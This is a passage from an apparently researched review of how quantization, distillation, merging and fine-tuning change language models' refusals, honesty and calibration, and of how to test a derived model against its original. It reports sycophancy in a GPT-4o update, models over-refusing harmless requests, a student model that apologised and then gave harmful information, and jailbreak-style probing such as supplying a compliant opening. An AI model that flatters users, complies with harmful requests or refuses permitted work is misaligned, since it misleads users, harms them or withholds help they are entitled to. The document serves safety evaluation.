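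*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) has the same restriction. The researchers built one safety adapter, a small set of added weights, for each of five models and reused it on four fine-tuned versions of that model, adjusting only one number per selected layer. Fine-tuning had raised the attack success rate by 7.7 points on average, and the adapter lowered it by 11.5. The absolute rates look doubtful, though, because the original Llama-3-8B complied with 33% of AdvBench requests according to the paper's judge, while *SafeSteer* reports 0.2% for the chat version of that model.

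In a small experiment with two Qwen2.5 chat models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) took a safety direction from each model and built it into the other's weights. Both became safer, and the smaller model did better with the larger one's direction than with its own. The method only works between models whose activations have the same width, and few of the models in the study shared a width. The two Qwen models already had safety training, so the transfer only had to strengthen refusals, not create them.

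### How on-policy distillation works

Distillation avoids the need for matching weights. In the on-policy form, the student learns from its own writing, one token at a time. Shang and colleagues took prompts from the data that had made SafeLM safe and repeated four steps:

1. The student writes two replies to a prompt, each up to 256 tokens long.
2. At each position, the student and the teacher both assign probabilities to the next token, given what the student has written so far.
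3. The loss measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.
4. A training step adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

The loss at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = sum over tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. To save computation, the team included only the student's 16 most likely tokens and rescaled both sets of probabilities to add up to 1.

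Suppose the student has answered a harmful request with "I'm sorry." and only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Student, p | Teacher, q | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| However | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.08 |
| This | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.21 |
| Please | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.11 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 |

The loss is high because the student assigns "However" a high probability and the teacher assigns it a low one. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.16.

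In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the replies. A safe teacher would rarely write "However" at this point, so the student would get little practice recovering from it. On-policy distillation gives the student that practice whenever it makes the mistake itself. In one example from the paper, after 250 training steps the student apologized but then gave the harmful information anyway. By step 500, it refused without giving the information.

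The full training loss also includes ordinary post-training data, with both instructions and refusals:

L = 0.7 × L_distillation + 0.3 × L_post-training

On-policy distillation therefore supplemented the usual safety training here rather than replacing it. Without the second term, the Llama-3.2-3B student lost about 4 points of general ability and its refusals were less durable. The team picked the 0.7 by comparing safety and ability on its own tests, so the results may be slightly inflated.

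### Safe at first, different after math training

The first student was SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same tokenizer as SafeLM. The table shows average attack success rates on the four sets of harmful requests, before and after the math training. Ability is the average score on four general tests before the math training. All figures are percentages.

| How SmolLM2 became safe | Before math | After math | Ability |
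|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training alone | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.00 |
| On-policy, ordinary safe teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.12 |
| Off-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.51 |
| On-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.20 |

Before the math training, the two students of SafeLM were about equally safe, complying with 0.31% and 0.16% of harmful requests. Afterward, one complied three times as often as the other, and the off-policy student was no safer than a model that had never had SafeLM as a teacher. A developer who checked refusals only right after the base swap could not have told which student would stay safer.

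After a change of base model, a low attack success rate shows that the new model refuses harmful requests now, but it provides very little evidence about whether those refusals are as durable as the old model's. The only way to find out is to train a copy of the new model further on harmless data and test it again.

The second row is also discouraging for the usual kind of base swap. Its teacher had learned safety in post-training, as most chat models have, and distilling from it produced refusals no more durable than those from post-training alone. The benefit seems to require a teacher whose own refusals are durable. The student in this row also learned on-policy, so the extra training alone can't explain SafeLM's advantage.

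It is less certain that training on the student's own writing caused the difference between the last two rows, because the two runs also used different losses. The off-policy run used the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights disagreements by the teacher's probabilities. A run with teacher-written text and the reverse divergence would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the loss.

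Shang and colleagues support their explanation by showing that on-policy distillation made harmful words much less likely in dangerous contexts, while post-training hardly changed their likelihood. But they chose the five words they show because both SafeLM and its on-policy student strongly suppressed them, so this evidence is weak.

The 5.16% figure also depends on the test. On 500 unsafe questions from another collection, BeaverTails, the on-policy student gave harmful answers 21.4% of the time after the same kind of math training, compared with 38.4% for post-training alone. That is an improvement, but still too high a rate to call the student safe.

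### Teaching a model with a different tokenizer

The Llama students split text into tokens differently from SafeLM. For example, SafeLM's tokenizer treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama's splits it into "ammon" and "ium", so the two models' probabilities at the same position no longer refer to the same piece of text.

Shang and colleagues handled the difference between Llama's and SafeLM's vocabularies with an existing method called GOLD (General On-policy Logit Distillation). It groups tokens so that each pair of groups covers the same text, and multiplies the probabilities within a group. If Llama gives "ammon" a probability of 0.5 and then "ium" 0.9, the whole word gets 0.45, which GOLD can compare with the probability SafeLM gives "ammonium" as a single token. GOLD compares probabilities directly for tokens that are in both vocabularies. For tokens that are in only one, it ranks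 each model's probabilities by size and compares those of equal rank.

A cruder method, Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), uses the fallback for everything. It also pairs tokens by position, so one word that the tokenizers split differently misaligns every later pair. Even with perfect pairing, sorting by size discards which token each probability belongs to. In the three-token example above, the student's and teacher's sorted probabilities are both 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so ULD would measure no difference between them, even though the student's most likely token is "However" and the teacher's is "This".

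| Student and method | Before math (%) | After math (%) | Ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, post-training alone | 0.55 | 18.74 | 51.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ULD | 1.05 | 23.58 | 49.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GOLD | 1.70 | 11.57 | 51.10 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-training alone | 0.47 | 16.66 | 52.08 |
| Llama-3-8B, GOLD | 0.44 | 11.86 | 54.51 |

For the smaller Llama, testing before math training gave a misleading ranking of the methods. GOLD had the highest attack success rate before the training and the lowest after it. The student did worse with ULD than with no teacher.

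The gain for the larger Llama is less reliable than the averages suggest. Nearly all of it comes from TDC, where the rate after math training was 10% with GOLD and 28% without. TDC seems to have only about 50 requests, since every rate on it is a multiple of 2%, yet it counts for a quarter of the average. On HarmBench the two versions were within one percentage point, and on JailbreakBench the GOLD student did slightly worse. SmolLM2, by contrast, improved on all four tests.

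### Images, over-caution and incomplete transfer

SafeLM, a text-only model, can also teach a model that accepts images. The student was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the team left the part that processes images unchanged. After either ordinary safety fine-tuning or on-policy distillation, the student complied with none of the harmful image requests. Further training on science questions raised the compliance rate to 33.26% for the fine-tuned version and 8.82% for the distilled version.

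The distilled version also kept more of its ability to read text in images, scoring 74.5% compared with 64.6%. But it was trained on general image conversations as well as the safety examples. Those conversations might account for some of its advantage, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with SmolLM2.

Students of a cautious teacher may become cautious about everything. *SafeSteer* explains that the reverse divergence tends to push a student toward a single way of refusing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, where the teacher was a copy of the student with written safety principles in its prompt. The student's safety score on one test rose from 68.6% to 99.5%, but its replies became short and formulaic. In direct comparisons of helpfulness, the student beat the original model only 25% of the time, where 50%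 would mean no change.

Adding the forward divergence at some positions brought that figure back to 46% but lost most of the safety gain. *SafeSteer* avoids much of the problem by applying the loss to only 50 tokens linked to refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the average attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.5% without reducing general ability. Both methods used a teacher built from the student's own model, so neither shows what happens when the base model changes. Shang and colleagues measured knowledge and reasoning in their students but not over-refusal.

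Their results also come from a single safety teacher, because hardly any other safety-pretrained models are available. None of the students' safety was as durable as SafeLM's. The SmolLM2 student's advantage over post-training disappeared once harmful examples made up 20% or more of the later training data, while SafeLM stayed much safer. The method also requires prompts from the teacher's safety pretraining and the teacher's token probabilities, so a developer whose old model is available only through a commercial service generally couldn't use it.

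## Truthfulness, calibration and admitting ignorance

A derived model's honesty can change without a change in its refusals, and vice versa. Researchers usually measure honesty in three parts. Truthfulness is how often a model gives true answers. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Abstention is declining to answer a question when the model doesn't know the answer.

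The studies in this section measure accuracy, calibration and abstention, so they can't show whether a derived model is more prone than its original to sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion) or strategic deception (misleading someone to achieve a goal). Agnihotri's quantization study came closer to measuring deception, finding that a 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied with more requests to deceive. But complying with such a request is mostly a failure to refuse, and a model could do it while answering its own user truthfully.

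### Lost knowledge and lost honesty

A model that gives fewer true answers has not necessarily become less honest. In Twagirayezu and Mitra's study, one 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored close to chance on medical exam questions. It would give many false medical answers because it could no longer work out the true ones.

In this invented example, two derived models give the same number of true answers to 1,000 questions for different reasons.

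| Model | Answers it knows | True answers given | Share of known answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| Derived, lost knowledge | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Derived, lost honesty | 800 | 540 | 67.5% |

An ordinary test would show a fall from 72% to 54% for both. To tell them apart, a researcher could first ask each question several times in neutral wording, and again as multiple choice, to estimate which questions each model can answer correctly. The researcher could then repeat the questions in a setting that encourages false answers, such as after the user confidently states a misconception. If the derived model gives more false answers than its original on questions that both can answer, that is evidence that it has become less honest. On questions that neither can answer, the researcher would compare how often they abstain.

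If a model answers falsely even in the neutral setting, this method would misclassify it as ignorant. A probe on the model's activations might detect some of these cases, if true and false statements still produce different activations.

### Quantization

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* ran TruthfulQA on its 51 combinations of model and format but doesn't report the scores, so it is unclear whether the builds whose refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points also gave more false answers. The paper does conclude that good text quality after quantization doesn't guarantee truthfulness either.

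Truthfulness was also harder to judge than refusal. The study's two judge models agreed on 91.1% of refusal labels but only 73.8% of TruthfulQA labels, so the choice of judge could easily account for a change of a few points in truthfulness.

Changes in calibration did not identify the builds that had lost refusals while keeping their text quality, in the 17 models for which the study tested this. With so few models, the test could have missed a moderate relationship, but it gives no support for using a calibration check in place of a refusal test.

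### Reasoning models and recent news

In their audit of reasoning models, Kini and colleagues measured abstention with questions about the news. One set dated from 2023, before the models' training data ended, and the other from August to December 2025, after it ended. The prompt stated the date and told the model to give only the exact answer.

The table compares each group of reasoning models with its original models, using averages calculated from the paper's results for individual models. An answer counts as correct if it matches or contains the expected answer. All figures are percentages.

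| Models | Declined, 2023 questions | Declined, 2025 questions | Correct, 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals of the distilled models | 11.5 | 26.7 | 14.8 |
| Distilled models | 5.0 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Originals of the reinforcement learning models | 15.6 | 20.1 | 12.2 |
| Reinforcement learning models | 7.0 | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| Originals of the models fine-tuned on traces | 10.9 | 23.3 | 14.6 |
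| Models fine-tuned on traces | 73.5 | 77.4 | 9.1 |

The distilled models declined 8.15% of the questions about events after their training, compared with 26.74% for the original models. They answered many more questions but got no more of them right. The share of questions that the models neither declined nor answered correctly rose from about 58% to 77%. The largest change was in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, where the original declined 24.35% of the questions and the distilled model declined 0.43%, apparently just one question.

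Whether a model declines the right questions matters more than how often it declines. The distilled models declined the 2025 questions only 3 percentage points more often than the 2023 ones, compared with about 15 points for their originals. The models fine-tuned on traces declined about three quarters of the questions in each set, so their high rate on the 2025 questions doesn't show that they recognized the limits of their knowledge.

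The reinforcement learning group declined less often than its originals but distinguished better between older and newer questions. It declined newer questions more often than older ones by about 10 points, compared with 4.5 for the originals. Most of this improvement came from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which declined 4.4% of the older questions and 23.9% of the newer ones, while its original declined about 16% of each. This model seems to have been better than its original at judging when to abstain, although Kini and colleagues treat the lower overall rate as a loss of abstention.

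The two sets of questions separate what the models know from what they don't rather poorly. The originals of the distilled models got about 15% right in both sets, so they evidently didn't know most of the 2023 answers either, and declining to answer those questions would often have been reasonable. Some of the 2025 answers could also be guessed. For example, one question asked which illness might be more severe in the United States because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates. The instruction to give only an exact answer probably discouraged all the models from admitting ignorance.

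DeepSeek trained all four distilled models from pretrained models, so they may never have learned the abstention that their chat counterparts had.

The audit also measured how far the smallest models' predictions had moved from those of the Qwen chat model on such questions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 12 for the distilled model, 8 for the reinforcement learning model and 294 for the model fine-tuned on traces. Although the first two had moved far less than the third, both declined to answer less than half as many of the 2025 questions as the chat model did. A small overall drift therefore does not guarantee that a model still admits ignorance.

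### Post-training makes models overconfident

The training that teaches a model to refuse can also damage its calibration. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven pretrained Gemma and Qwen models with the versions their developers had instruction-tuned to act as assistants.

They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by the model's confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

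ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60% of its answers with 90% confidence and gets half of them right. It gives the other 40% with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the pretrained models had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.07. After post-training, their ECE was 0.33 to 0.66. The models had become much more confident, but their accuracy had changed by no more than about 3 points in either direction. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%.

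A pretrained model is well calibrated but refuses little. Its chat version refuses more but is overconfident, so a change that moves the chat model back toward its pretrained state could improve its calibration while weakening its refusals.

Hu and colleagues made such a change deliberately by merging each chat model with its base model. The table shows their results for Gemma-3-12B, where λ is the chat model's share of the merge. Instruction following is the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model meets explicit requirements such as word counts. A higher ToxiGen score means a safer model.

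| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instruction following (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat model) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

An equal merge was more accurate than either parent on MMLU-Pro and had half the chat model's calibration error. For Llama-3.1-8B, merging with λ at 0.7 raised accuracy on GPQA from the chat model's 29.1% to 33.0% and reduced expected calibration error from 0.32 to 0.07.

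The paper recommends λ = 0.5 as a simple default, but that setting lowered Gemma-3-12B's instruction-following score by almost 30 points, which would make the model a poor assistant. At λ = 0.9, the model still followed instructions well, but its ToxiGen score dropped by 28 points and its calibration error fell by only a fifth.

It isn't clear how serious that drop is in practice. The ToxiGen score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, which suggests a floor, such as a model giving the same response to every item. ToxiGen was also created as a dataset for detecting hate speech, so it provides little evidence about refusals of harmful requests, which Hu and colleagues didn't measure. They did test hazardous knowledge, which barely changed, but that test doesn't measure refusals either.

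They also say that no merged model was less safe than the public base model. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B contradict this, since all nine merges scored lower on ToxiGen (57.8 to 59.3) than the base (60.3). The differences are small, but they are consistent with Hammoud and colleagues' finding that a merge can be less safe than either parent.

A developer who only wants better confidence estimates can use temperature scaling, which is less risky. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which lowers confidence but doesn't change how the answers rank. Hu and colleagues point out that it can't improve accuracy and needs labeled examples for each task. But it doesn't change the weights, so it shouldn't affect refusals if the developer applies it only to the reported confidence.

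### Merging specialists or mixing their data

A developer who wants a model to be helpful, honest and harmless can train one model on a mixture of data for all three, or train separate models and merge them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared three ways of mixing the data with 13 ways of merging the models, including one they devised. They further trained two chat models on pairs of better and worse replies.

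Their honesty score comes from HaluEval-Wild, which tests for hallucination (stating invented information as fact). They also report scores on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, and OR-Bench, an over-refusal test. Higher is better on all three tests, so a high OR-Bench score means fewer needless refusals.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 |
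| Best data mix | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 |
| Best merge | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 |
| Best data mix | 42.50 | 62.05 | 81.85 | 75.28 |
| Best merge | 43.15 | 61.50 | 84.25 | 80.25 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is the better approach. Their overall measure averages the relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On Llama the best merge gained 14.97% and the best mix 10.16%, and on Mistral they gained 3.36% and 1.53%. But the best merge in both cases was their own new method, and by their figures nine of the 13 merging methods did worse than the best mix on each model. (The mix's separate Llama scores imply a gain of only about 8.8%, which would put six merging methods behind it instead of nine.)

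For honesty alone, whether merging scores higher than mixing depends on the model. On Llama, eight of the 13 merges scored above the best mix. On Mistral, every merge scored below every mix, and all of them scored below the original model. Neither approach preserved the gain of a specialist trained for honesty, which had scored 65.20.

The overall harmlessness score also makes the best Llama merge look safer than it was. The score is the average of the safety score and the score on OR-Bench, which measures needless refusals. All of the merge's gain came from OR-Bench, and its safety score fell slightly.

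Training for one property also affected others. Training Mistral for harmlessness lowered its honesty score from 62.17 to 59.00, while the same training left Llama's almost unchanged. Training for honesty made both models safer but also more prone to needless refusals, and Mistral's OR-Bench score fell from 74.68 to 60.82. This may be because honesty and refusal rely on some of the same mechanisms.

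### Refusals from ignorance and from caution

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for that overlap inside Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about a fictional person, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as private information about a real person. The other two are close variants that the model should answer.

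They then calculated a direction for each kind of refusal by comparing activations on each prompt a model should refuse with activations on that prompt's answerable variant. Arditi and colleagues used a similar method for harmful requests.

The directions for ignorance and caution overlapped heavily at the layer where they were most similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. The two kinds of refusal became easier to tell apart in the later layers, where the ignorance direction aligned with features linked to uncertainty and the caution direction with features linked to safety and policy.

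A probe trained to recognize refusals from caution was also 80 to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance, but a probe trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58 to 63% accurate on refusals from caution, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The choice of prompts could explain part of the overlap. One template asks how to find a named person's phone number, and a model might decline to give a fictional person's number partly for privacy reasons, even though the refusal is counted as admitting ignorance. The team also kept only prompts that all six test models handled as intended, so the overlap may differ for borderline questions.

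If the two kinds of refusal share part of a mechanism, a change that damages the shared part should weaken both. Wollschläger's experiment is loosely consistent with this prediction, since removing the averaged refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B also lowered its TruthfulQA score. Kini's audit is only partly consistent with it. The distilled models declined fewer unanswerable news questions and complied with more harmful requests than their chat counterparts, but they refused more harmless ethics questions and more requests for personal details.

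Teaching a model one kind of refusal can also make it worse at answering questions it knows. Son and colleagues trained extra versions of their three chat models to decline both unknown and unsafe requests. Models that learned to decline unknown requests first kept their general ability and still answered questions they knew. Models that learned to decline unsafe requests first had high rates of safety refusal but gave substantially fewer correct answers. Developers who add abstention training to a model that already refuses harmful requests are also teaching safety refusals first, so they should check that the model still answers ordinary factual questions.

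## How to test a derived model against its original

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

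The update's post-training included several changes, among them an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations of math, coding and chat behavior, and the small group of users who got it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called that the wrong decision. User approval was a poor check for sycophancy because people may well prefer a model that agrees with them.

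Afterward, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. The account gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the shift was. Better statistics would not have helped without prompts that invite flattery, but they do help with the more common problem of deciding whether a change in a score is real.

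### Keep everything except the model the same

The tester first has to choose the original. For a quantized or fine-tuned model, the original is the exact checkpoint the developer started from. Kaya published a digital fingerprint of each original's files so that others can confirm they have the same files. A model built on a new base has no such checkpoint, so the most useful comparison is with the model it will replace. That comparison shows what will change for users, but not which part of the training caused it.

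The prompts must match exactly, including the chat template's markers. Llama's template inserts the current date, so the same request can give the model different input on different days, and Kaya had to hold the date constant. The software that runs the models can also affect the results. Kaya ran two unquantized models in both of the programs used in the study, and their compliance rates differed between programs by 2.5 and 0.8 points, neither of which was significant. Without this check, a tester could mistake an effect of the software for an effect of quantization.

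Both models also need the same decoding settings, which control how they choose each token. When Kaya's models always chose the most likely token, repeating a run gave identical text. With random sampling, two runs of the same weights received different labels on 15 to 19% of prompts. Always choosing the most likely token removes this random variation from the comparison. But deployed models usually sample, so a release test should also collect several replies per prompt at the settings users will get.

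The limit on reply length can also change the result. Kaya's 128-token limit cut off 85% of the replies from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B. Many of those replies opened like a refusal and had just started to comply when they were cut off. The automated judge and the human labels disagreed on 28% of the replies that hit the limit and 13% of those that didn't.

### Count the changes in each direction

The next step is to run both models on the same prompts and sort the results into four groups. These are Kaya's results for Llama-3.2-3B on 400 harmful prompts written like jailbreaks.

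| | 4-bit copy complies | 4-bit copy does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complies | 126 | 54 |
| Original does not comply | 13 | 207 |

The compliance rate fell from 180 in 400 to 139 in 400, or by 10.3 points. McNemar's test uses only the 67 prompts on which the models differ. If rounding had no overall effect, each of those changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would be

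p = 2 × (C(67, 0) + C(67, 1) + … + C(67, 13)) / 2⁶⁷ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷

Here C(67, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 67 changes go in the rarer direction. A quick approximation is (54 − 13)² / (54 + 13) = 25.1, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.003, which is far weaker evidence from the same data. Pairing helps because it removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder to refuse than others.

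*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version of the test for developers who only want to detect losses. It takes the cases where the two models disagree, estimates the share in which the new model is worse, and tests whether that share is above one half. For Kaya's Llama, only 13 of the 67 changes were toward compliance, so this test would not detect a loss. That result is correct for harmful requests, but the same 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests in the same style. A one-sided test therefore needs a second test for over-refusal.

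### Compare with a change that shouldn't matter

Some labels change even when the model hasn't changed in any important way. Kaya measured this by running the same test on a null, a near-identical build of the model. The null was an 8-bit copy, and its compliance rate on the 400 prompts stayed close to the original's.

A null result can also include many changed labels. In Kaya's other test, where each reply already had a compliant opening, the 4-bit Llama's label differed from the original's on 104 of 562 prompts (18.5%), with 52 changes in each direction. The 8-bit copy changed 10.1% of labels. Two sampled runs of the original differed on 18.9%, so on this test the 4-bit copy behaved much like another sample from the original.

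An 8-bit copy of the original can serve as a null comparison for a fine-tuned or merged model too. If this copy shows a clear net shift from the original, the tester should check the setup for faults before drawing conclusions about the derived model.

### Decide in advance what would block a release

The developer should write down the largest acceptable loss for each test before running it, because a developer who sees the results first can usually find a reason to accept a particular loss. The developer should also keep some prompts unused until the final comparison, because effects that look large at first often shrink on new data, as Qwen3-4B's did in Kaya's study.

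The same limit won't suit every test. A 3-point rise is modest if the original complies with 45% of the prompts, but it quadruples a rate of 1%. For the most harmful requests, it makes more sense for a person to review every new case of compliance. Even a perfect score on a small set is weak evidence about such requests, because a model that refuses all of 100 prompts could still have a true compliance rate as high as 3% on similar prompts (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

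Running many tests also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real changes, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Kaya used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. One apparent drop in Qwen2.5-3B's refusals of harmless requests had a p-value of 0.014 before correction. It was the smallest of six, so the correction raised it to 0.083, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

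### How many prompts a test needs

The required number depends on d, the share of labels that change in either direction, and s, the net shift the tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level,

n ≈ (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − s²))² / s²

If 10% of labels change and the net shift is 5 points, d is 0.10 and s is 0.05. The expression in parentheses is 0.62 + 0.26 = 0.88, and 0.88² / 0.05² gives about 310 prompts.

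| Net shift to detect | Prompts if 10% of labels change | Prompts if 20% of labels change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |

The null also helps here by giving a lower estimate of d before the main test. Rewordings of one request don't count as separate prompts, since a model tends to treat them alike. Kaya calculated the margins of error for SORRY-Bench from the benchmark's 120 underlying questions rather than from every rewording.

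Many safety tests are much smaller than this. If a test has 50 prompts and 10% of labels change, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06 even when all five changes are toward compliance. The numbers in the table apply to each result the developer wants to report separately, so a test that covers four languages needs about four times as many prompts.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

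Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, a derived model complies with eight that the original refused and refuses three that the original complied with. Its refusal rate is 5 points lower, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.23, so the developer reports no significant difference. The 90% interval for the loss runs from about −0.4 to 10.4 points, so the model may have become considerably less safe, and 100 requests were too few to show it.

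An equivalence test assumes that the two models differ until the data show otherwise. The tester chooses a margin, such as 5 points either way, and calls the models equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in their scores lies inside it. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a loss as large as the margin and the other ruling out a gain that large. A small test produces a wide interval, so a derived model can't pass just because there was too little data to detect a difference.

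In Kaya's results for Llama with the compliant opening, neither the automated judge nor the human labels showed a significant shift, but only the judge's result supports a claim of equivalence. Its 90% interval for the shift was −3.0 to +3.0 points, which is inside the 5-point margin. The estimate from human labels was also close to zero, at +0.7, but it used far fewer labels and its interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7.

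If 10% of labels change and the true shift is zero, a tester needs about 340 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 950 for 3 points. A developer who requires a model to pass every equivalence test doesn't need the Holm correction, because extra tests can only make passing harder.

Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs about as well as its original, taken from method papers, official model cards and software vendors. Readers could not check any of them against a standard set by its author. Singh also found that the number of changed answers was typically about five times the net change in accuracy, so an accuracy difference of a fraction of a point can hide many changed answers. These claims concern ability, but a claim that a compressed model is "as safe as the original" needs the same kind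 of evidence.

### What the prompts should cover

Harmful requests should come in several styles, and harmless ones should include both ordinary questions and questions that only sound risky. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a Llama-2 model that refused to explain how to kill a Python process, on the grounds that it couldn't help with harming a living being. The ranking of models can also depend on which set of harmless requests is used. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of requests in OR-Bench and 4.2% in XSTest, while Teuken-7B refused 4.6% and 11.1%, respectively.

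The results also need a breakdown by subject. In the same study, Airavata-7B gave unsafe replies to 4.2% of all the toxic prompts in one benchmark, but to 9.0% of those about mental disability. A derived model could lose its protection for one group while its average rate of unsafe replies hardly changes.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested only in English, as did *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. Quantization can damage refusals in Korean and Arabic while leaving them intact in English, so a developer should test the model in every language people will use it in.

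A tester needs separate prompts for honesty, as the last section explained. Asking questions after a user states a misconception would also catch some of the sycophancy that OpenAI missed. To catch the rest, the tester would need conversations in which a user seeks approval for a bad plan or for anger at someone, because these have no single correct answer.

A fixed list of harmful requests can miss most of a model's weakness, as the merging experiments showed, so testers should also try rewordings and an adaptive search on both models, with the same search budget for each. A less demanding test to add is supplying the opening words of a reply. When Kaya supplied the first two tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful output 10.9% of the time in its original form and 17.6% at 4 bits. The gap was much smaller without a supplied opening.

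If other people will be able to train the model further, the developer should also briefly fine-tune copies of the original and derived models on the same harmless data, with the same settings, and repeat the refusal tests on both. One pass over school math problems revealed a safety difference between two students of SafeLM that had looked almost equally safe. The retest adds two short training runs, and a company that neither releases the weights nor offers fine-tuning may not need it.

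### Checking the judge

Judge models agree much more about refusals than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, judge the same replies. The over-refusal rates from the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990), but the harmful compliance rates were much less so (r = 0.356). On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with Llama-3.3-70B as judge and 1.12% with Qwen2.5-32B. The judges disagreed mostly about replies that mixed help with warnings or gave only indirect assistance.

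One of the researchers then read 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. A person could not agree with both so often if the judges had given opposite answers each time. The researcher may have counted refusals and safe answers as the same, which would make the judges look more reliable than their original labels were.

A judge's errors distort the comparison even when they affect both models equally. In Kaya's test with the compliant opening, the judge marked 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, while the human labels implied 38%. Some of the replies it marked were harmless, so it caught only about half of the harmful ones. With such a judge, a true rise of 10 points would appear as roughly 5, and a model could pass a 5-point limit it should fail. Errors that differ between the models are worse, because they can make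 the models appear to differ when they don't.

Kaya's method for checking the judge needs relatively few human labels. For each model, Kaya labeled every pair of replies that the judge had labeled differently, plus random samples of 25 pairs it had labeled harmful in both and 25 it had labeled harmless in both. Each sample represented its whole group. For Qwen2.5-3B, the harmless group contained 393 prompts, so each labeled pair counted for about 16. This concentrates the labeling where the judge found a change, but one unexpected label in a random sample can change the estimate a lot, which helps explain the wide margin of error. Labeling more pairs from the sampled groups would narrow it.

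Kaya labeled 800 replies this way without knowing which model had written each one. Other testers should do the same, preferably with a second labeler, which Kaya did not have. If the human labels and the judge give different estimates of the size of a loss, the larger estimate is the cautious choice until more labels resolve the difference.

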